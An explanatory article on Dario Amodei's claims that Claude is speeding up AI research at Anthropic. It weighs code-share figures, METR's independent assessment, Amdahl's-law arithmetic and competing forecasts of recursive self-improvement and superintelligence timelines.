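# Dario Amodei on AI that speeds up AI research

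## What Amodei claims about AI building AI

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. He previously led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models, at OpenAI. He left at the end of 2020, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations, and started Anthropic with colleagues. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of language models. Claude answers questions in a chat window and also works as an agent. A user can give it a goal, and it will write programs, run them, read the results and keep working for hours. Anthropic's staff use it this way to build later versions of Claude.

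Amodei argues that this has started a feedback loop in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps more with the next one. If the loop ran to its end, an AI would design and develop its own successor without people, which is called full recursive self-improvement.

### Compute, scaling laws and powerful AI

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that, all else equal, more training gives smoothly better results across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He and his later co-founders were among the first to document these laws, while still at OpenAI. Training a model takes compute, the computing power that companies also need to run finished models and test ideas. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei illustrated the pattern with round numbers in which each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 percentage points. A $1 million model might solve 20%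 of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Amodei calls an improvement that halves the cost of a given result a 2x "compute multiplier". With it, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He guessed in the same essay that better methods and more efficient hardware together cut the cost about fourfold each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy ten times as much after roughly 20 months, enough for the next 20 percentage points. If the improvements came twice as fast, this would take ten months. AI can therefore speed up AI progress without extra money by helping researchers find multipliers sooner.

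Amodei calls the level of AI he expects "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition from his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have every tool a remote worker has, and it could control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. It would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee does. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or in teams, although slow software or the physical world might limit them. The copies matter most for the feedback loop, because a company that has just trained such a model already has the chips to run them as an enormous research staff.

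### The loop, one step at a time

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the hardest documents came last. Somebody decides that this question deserves time and compute ahead of others, and somebody writes the code to reorder the documents. The team then trains small models both ways and compares them. If the new order works better, the team uses it to train the next large model. They evaluate that model, and if the results are good enough, staff use it to work on the next batch of ideas.

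Claude's share of this work in 2026 varied widely from step to step. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, another co-founder, wrote in June of that year. People kept the largest role in choosing research questions. Favaro and Clark report large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and they think people still have an advantage in "research taste", the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

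Anthropic tested a small part of that judgement: choosing the next step within a project, which is much easier than choosing the project. Its staff collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the human was known to have chosen poorly at all of these moments. On 127 others, where the human's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

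By 2026, Claude wrote most of the code, and engineers directed and reviewed its work. An automated Claude reviewer checked each proposed change for bugs and security flaws, but human review still became a bottleneck.

AI agents did well at running experiments when someone else had set the goal. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry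 over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic's chief science officer describes two stages of training the large model in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns from a mass of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Much of the human work in training is keeping the systems running, and Claude had taken over some of that too. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Favaro and Clark say such work usually takes two to three days.

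In evaluation, Claude often did the grading, as in the test of research judgement above, and people decided which results to believe. The last step is to use the new model to help build the next one. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), an Associated Press story, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August 2026. When a better model is ready, the company can put it into all of those roles at once.

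In September 2026, Anthropic tried to sum up these steps in one index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. In about 90% of cases, Claude did at least "large chunks" of the work under close human direction. No task reached AL5. Because Claude models rated Claude's own contribution,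 the growth from February to August is probably more informative than the exact level.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Amodei makes three claims about AI building AI. He says that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, that its help makes the next model arrive sooner, and that AI will soon build the next model alone. People who accept one claim tend to accept the next, but each needs its own evidence.

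The code claim could be true and the speed claim false, because writing code is only part of the work. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Say that coding takes up 40% of the time between one model and the next, and that Claude makes it ten times faster. The 40% shrinks to 4%, the other 60% stays as it was, and the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even instant coding would give less than 1.7. (The 40% is invented; nobody outside the company knows the real share.)

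Favaro and Clark report that staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up. This work may be useful, and it increases the amount of code, but it doesn't necessarily bring the next model closer. Favaro and Clark also describe more new ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue, which suggests that writing code was already no longer the main constraint.

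Speed also doesn't imply autonomy. If Claude did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, models would arrive ten times as fast, but each would still need people. A lab could therefore be moving dangerously fast long before AI could build models on its own. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a related objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

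Favaro and Clark also distinguish AI doing most of the development from full recursive self-improvement. On their evidence, they think the most likely future is one where AI does most of the work and the gains compound, while people still set directions and judge results. Full recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI can learn research taste like everything else. They suspect it can, much as AI systems went from bad to good at explaining why a joke is funny. They also state the opposing view that a great researcher's judgement may not come from more data and compute at all, in which case full self-improvement would need some new idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, so even he, who expects the pace to keep rising, leaves a sizeable chance that it does not happen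 by then.

### How Amodei's statements grew stronger

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. If China could not get millions of them, he reasoned, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. He added that this temporary lead might become a lasting one because "AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems". The essay mentions AI building AI only in that clause, as a future possibility that would benefit whichever side got there first, and does not treat it as a danger.

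A year later, in January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* made all three claims within two sentences. Amodei wrote that because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, it was "already substantially accelerating the rate of our progress" towards the next generation of systems. He described no intermediate step between writing the code and speeding up progress. He added that the loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point at which one generation of AI builds the next autonomously, which would put that point between early 2027 and early 2028. He based this forecast on five years of watching progress from inside the company and on a look at the models due in the following months. He hedged the dates, asking readers to assume only that his intuition was "at least somewhat correct", but stated as fact that the loop had begun.

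Amodei was more restrained in his next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He extended the code claim from Anthropic to the major AI companies in general, and wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. He said little about the loop itself. He wrote that "the iterative ability of AI to build even better AI" might add to economic growth, and in a footnote he referred readers to Favaro and Clark for data on "the possibility of recursive self-improvement". He did not repeat the forecast of one to two years, but he wanted mandatory tests to cover automated research as a risk in its own right.

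Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI's growing part in making new AI. The essay came out on 12 September, while METR's researchers were still going through Anthropic's internal data, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His claim about speed was much larger than January's, since he now described AI as the main cause of an acceleration across the industry. He called the process recursive self-improvement and said that it was "starting to happen". In June, Favaro and Clark had kept that term for an AI that develops its successor with full autonomy, and had written that Anthropic was not there yet. Five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published the index in which no task had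 reached AL5, so by their definition it still was not there.

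## Does code written by Claude make AI progress faster?

Amodei's best-known claim about code began as a forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Favaro and Clark later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

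### What the code share counts

The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. In October he said that the forecast had come true on most teams at Anthropic. In January 2026 the company put the share of its code written by Claude at 70–90%, and in May Favaro and Clark put it at more than 80%. These figures count different things, which may be why they show no clear rise even though Claude was getting much better. The 90% that Anthropic's leaders cite includes scripts and experimental code. The January range covers the whole company, including the teams where Amodei had not said the forecast came true. The May figure covers only lines that engineers had merged into the shared code that the company's systems run on.

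The May figure is probably too low. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and that the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated. A rough calculation supports them. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had typed a fifth of that by hand, they would have been typing 1.6 times as much as they merged in 2024. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported having written no code for about five months.

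It is harder to say whether the forecast came true on time inside Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that code output per person in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times the old level. If engineers were still typing as much code as before, Claude wrote only 60% of the total. For Claude to have written 90%, engineers must have cut their own typing to a quarter of its old level. They may have done so, and scripts would raise Claude's share further, but the main evidence that the forecast came true is Amodei's statement.

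Amodei's forecast was not limited to his own company, and it did not come true across the wider industry. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed that AI had written 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Google's Sundar Pichai said the share of new code was more than 30%. Neither company announced anything close to 90% that year. But in July 2026, Kwa remarked that people now wrote very little code by hand, so outside Anthropic the forecast looks too early rather than wildly wrong.

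Amodei thinks engineers are still needed when AI writes 90% of the code. At the Council he said that a programmer still has to decide what the program should do, how it fits with other code and whether its design is secure. In October he added that a company might need as many engineers as before, or more, because each could focus on the hardest tenth of the work and supervise AI models doing the rest. He expects this to be temporary because he thinks AI will eventually do the remaining work too.

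### From more code to more research

*When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark (some press reports wrongly credit Amodei), reports an eightfold rise in merged code. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

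Kwa tried to estimate how much the extra code could increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard tool in economics, research output is then the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

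This estimate depends little on how well code can substitute for the other work, but it depends more on how useful the extra lines are. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude's code is similarly wordy (Kwa tries a factor of 1.83), the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research falls to roughly 2. Researchers may also be making tools they barely need and would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

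Even so, when researchers get 2.5 times as much done, AI improves less than 2.5 times faster, because they also need compute to test their ideas. To estimate the speedup, Kwa raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. That turns 2.5 into about 1.7. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with less than twice the progress, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that its own acceleration was well short of a doubling.

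Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Favaro and Clark find large gains plausible but expect the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, reports a much lower estimate by Greenblatt of a 1.6-fold gain in labour, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times faster.

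There are good reasons to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) warned, in reporting its own survey on AI use, that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

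The slowdown result is out of date, however. METR (2026) thinks that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it has only very weak evidence of how much. Many developers declined to join its newer trial because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

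Tests with a fixed task avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Favaro and Clark caution that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. This test and the test of 129 research decisions, where Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, each show a large improvement at one kind of work, but neither measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve.

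### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR first examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

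The main public evidence comes from a capability index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this version 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index also needs an assumption about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones, which affects how much credit a model gets for solving them. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later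 rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR judged, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of its team disagreed with the conclusion. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report that METR warned that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much.

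Anthropic's own estimate was not far away. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not doubled the pace. A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. (Whether that crosses one of Anthropic's safety thresholds is in dispute: METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models already had.)

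METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and this share applies to the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, but now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

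Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could say where the redactions were. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its judgement is still worth more than Anthropic's because METR chose its methods and reached its conclusions independently, but the 80% is an informed guess that nobody else can reproduce.

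### Other explanations for the acceleration

More compute could also explain faster progress. When Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, Todd noted that it cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. He thought an unusually big training run, or Anthropic catching up after a slow period, explained its results better than AI-assisted research did. METR later saw the internal figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

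A single jump is also a less likely explanation than it was in spring. From public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the newer internal models no longer fit this explanation, and that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data quite well, which would still be a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one.

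The catching-up explanation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a low starting point makes any later rise look steeper. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is most sensitive to progress in the areas where Claude has improved most. Those skills also matter most for the feedback loop, so this weakens claims about AI in general more than claims about AI research.

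Some of the change may come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry and found it on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. They jumped ahead when they arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, partway through the period that METR used as its baseline. That release cannot explain a sudden change in October, but slower progress before reasoning models could have lowered the baseline.

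METR's estimate also has an awkward implication for how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra, who is also at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, which gives four to nine times.

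Cotra thinks the true figure may now be nearer ten, because researchers have used up the easier improvements. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the match between ten and 12 encouraging, but people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Only a few months earlier, Kwa's estimate from code output was 2.5. Kwa assumed that AI helped only with coding, and newer models are better, so part of the gap may be real. Otherwise, either AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the pace has not doubled.

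### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind is a rough comparison. AI also wrote most of its production code, but in October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

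This is the clearest evidence that a high share of AI-written code does not guarantee faster progress. It counts against Amodei's September claim that AI was the main cause of an acceleration across the field. It does not refute METR's finding, because the two companies may use AI differently and each measured itself on its own index.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks after the October report. Both statements may also have been true all along, if new improvements were getting harder to find and AI's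 help kept the index rising at its old rate.

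## What could slow the loop, and what that means for timelines

If AI research gets harder as quickly as AI gets better at it, AI can take over more and more of the work without the research speeding up. Amodei wrote about limits of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about how quickly powerful AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and it has only a footnote on AI that builds better AI. But it begins with a general way of working out how much extra intelligence speeds things up, which can also be applied to AI research.

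### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei wants people to ask how much faster or better a task gets done if more intelligence goes into it and nothing else changes. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists ask the same question about adding one more worker or machine. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

Amodei lists five things that can keep the returns to intelligence low. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own rate however clever the experimenter is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, he writes, but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better forecaster could predict them only slightly further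 ahead. Fourth, people add constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip before they become unreliable.

Amodei uses this list to reject two opposite predictions. The first is that superior intelligence will build on itself and solve every problem within seconds or days. He replies that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments. The second is that data and social factors already set the pace, so AI smarter than people would add very little. He takes this seriously and credits the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising it. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster. He also expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the limits. For example, it might invent a laboratory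 test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, which would give 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. He thinks biologists now make about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

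Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require biology to go at least 100 times as fast. He doubts the one-year version more because some experiments take a fixed time and scientists have to repeat them a few times to learn anything. Running thousands side by side gives more results, but it doesn't make any of them finish sooner. He calls these figures guesses. The CRISPR example also depends on hindsight, since a discovery looks easier once somebody has made it.

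### The same limits in AI research

Amodei did not go through the five factors for AI research. In the footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. He thought AI would keep getting smarter quickly until other factors limited what it could do. By September 2026, he considered AI's help the main reason for faster progress across the field. Either he had changed his mind about the size of the effect, or he had come to think the limits were further away.

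A few of his examples do concern computing. He says that hardware and existing software have their own speeds, as cells do, and that the physical world limits how fast an AI can learn, including through training. He also mentions the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit. The rest of the comparison with AI research extends his list and is not his own.

Much of AI research can move quickly. Code and small experiments run on computers, so a lab can try thousands of ideas at once and see results within hours. But the large training runs that follow can take weeks or months. They also need chips and electricity, and a new chip factory or power station takes years to build. AI could design a better chip in the meantime, but a factory would still have to make it.

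Data is less of a problem when software can score the result, because a lab can produce more data by running another experiment. Data is scarcer for qualities that no test captures well, such as good judgement. Complexity matters because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, for example, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly. Human constraints include the time people need to review AI's work, and could include deliberate limits such as waiting periods, during which a company would be barred from using a new model to make later ones more capable. Physical laws probably matter least over the next few years, since labs can still get more computing power by buying more chips.

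### How much one slow step matters

Amdahl's law, the formula for how much faster a whole job gets when part of it speeds up, gives a rough idea of how much a slow step can hold back the rest. If a lab takes 12 months to get from one model to the next, and AI can do two thirds of the work four times as fast, the eight months of work that AI can help with shrink to two. The other four months don't change, so the next model arrives in six months and the lab goes twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, those four months would remain, so the lab could go at most three times as fast.

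That limit holds only while AI's share stays at two thirds. If each model can do work that the previous one couldn't, the limit rises. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates for any real lab.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does its share 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI does its share 10 times as fast | Limit if AI does its share instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
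| Two thirds | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 95% barely increases the overall pace if AI is only four times as fast as people, but doubles it if AI is nearly instant. A sudden acceleration therefore requires AI both to become much faster at the work it already does and to take over nearly all the rest.

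One step that AI can't shorten would prevent this. If two of the 12 months are a training run of fixed length, AI's share can't go above five sixths, and the lab can't go more than six times as fast. Real labs can soften this limit by working on the next model while the current one trains, and a better training method may shorten the run. AI's help may also make each new model a bigger improvement, which the formula leaves out.

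AI's share seems to be rising at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark report that on the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. AI is also taking over part of the code review, which became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code. But Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, so code review still needs people.

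### Why progress might stall

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, and progress stalls in only one of them, while the world spends years absorbing the AI it already has. In the second, which they think most likely, gains compound. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, the pace depends on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

They give two main reasons why progress might stall. AI might never learn great research judgement without a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. The supply chain might also limit progress, because chip factories, electricity grids or the links between chips might not expand fast enough, or a shock could suddenly cut the supply of compute or power.

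Favaro and Clark don't think a stall is likely, because every capability they can measure has followed the same upward curve without levelling off yet. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a curve that will eventually flatten can look exponential for a long time, and a shortage of electricity wouldn't affect test scores until it began to delay training.

The delay from poor judgement can be estimated. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two kinds of research taste. One is a sense of which small-scale results will hold up in a large model. AI can learn this by trial and error, because a lab soon finds out whether it was right. The other is a sense of whether a better test score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to check. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence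 (AI far beyond the best human experts) will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

In ronbodkin's simulation, if AI improves at both kinds of taste equally fast, it overtakes top human experts in June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is assumed, not measured, but even such a large handicap delays the date by only 20 months. Compute grows on a fixed path of about 180% a year in both cases, so the simulation doesn't cover a shortage of chips.

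### Why the limits might not matter soon

Favaro and Clark argue that AI can speed up research a great deal even if it never develops good research taste. Breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If Claude did nearly all of it, each person could spend their time setting directions for far more work than before.

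This is a good answer to the worry about taste, but it strengthens the worry about compute. Favaro and Clark themselves write that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. A lab whose AI produces ideas and code almost for free will soon have more experiments than its chips can run.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Chan and Huamani give computing power and data as examples of constraints that were not holding Anthropic back, and Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. METR had seen the internal figures behind its estimate that progress had doubled, so its findings count for more than an outsider's guess.

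Readers can't check this finding, though, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. And the finding covers one company for one year, so it doesn't rule out a later slowdown across the industry, such as one caused by an electricity shortage in 2029.

Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude will lead most of that research by mid-2027, and research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This would happen only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Those last tasks include choosing what to work on, where people still have their clearest advantage.

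Cotra goes further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This builds on Cotra's estimate that AI already speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Because improvements keep getting harder to find and the company can't hire much faster than it used to, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. If better models make that contribution grow faster than necessary, the pace rises again and even better models arrive sooner.

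The weak point is how labour and compute combine. In Cotra's Cobb-Douglas formula, more labour always helps, and 100 times as much labour would make methods improve ten times as fast with no extra compute. In Amodei's air force analogy, extra pilots are useless once every plane has one. AI research is probably somewhere between the two, since a clever researcher can get more out of each experiment but can't learn much without running any. Cotra's formula may be a fair approximation for a tenfold gain in labour but a poor one for a thousandfold gain. No lab has yet been able to test this.

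### When powerful AI arrives, and when its benefits do

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic cited the essay when it told the White House's science policy office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a firmer forecast than the essay had made. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the submission and argues for scepticism about the forecast.

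Amodei's dates have since moved back a little. In January 2026 he thought AI might be one to two years from building its successor alone, and in June he said powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. He bases these forecasts on the steady gains from scaling and, more recently, on the loop. Chan and Huamani report that METR wrote in November that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Late 2026 was therefore probably too early, but Anthropic researchers described signs that such contributions could come soon.

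Other forecasters disagree by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, partly because of AI's progress in fields where software can check the answers. In late November he hosted a debate between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

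Amodei estimates that a century of progress in biology would take 5–10 years once powerful AI exists. The loop can make powerful AI arrive sooner, but it doesn't shorten those 5–10 years by much. If the loop moved the arrival from 2029 to 2027, the cures he hopes for would come in 2032–2037 instead of 2034–2039.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that much of the disagreement about AI's dangers is about what happens after that point. Many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests comparing such views by asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year if AI could do all their intellectual work. Amodei's estimate for biology is about ten years of progress per year.

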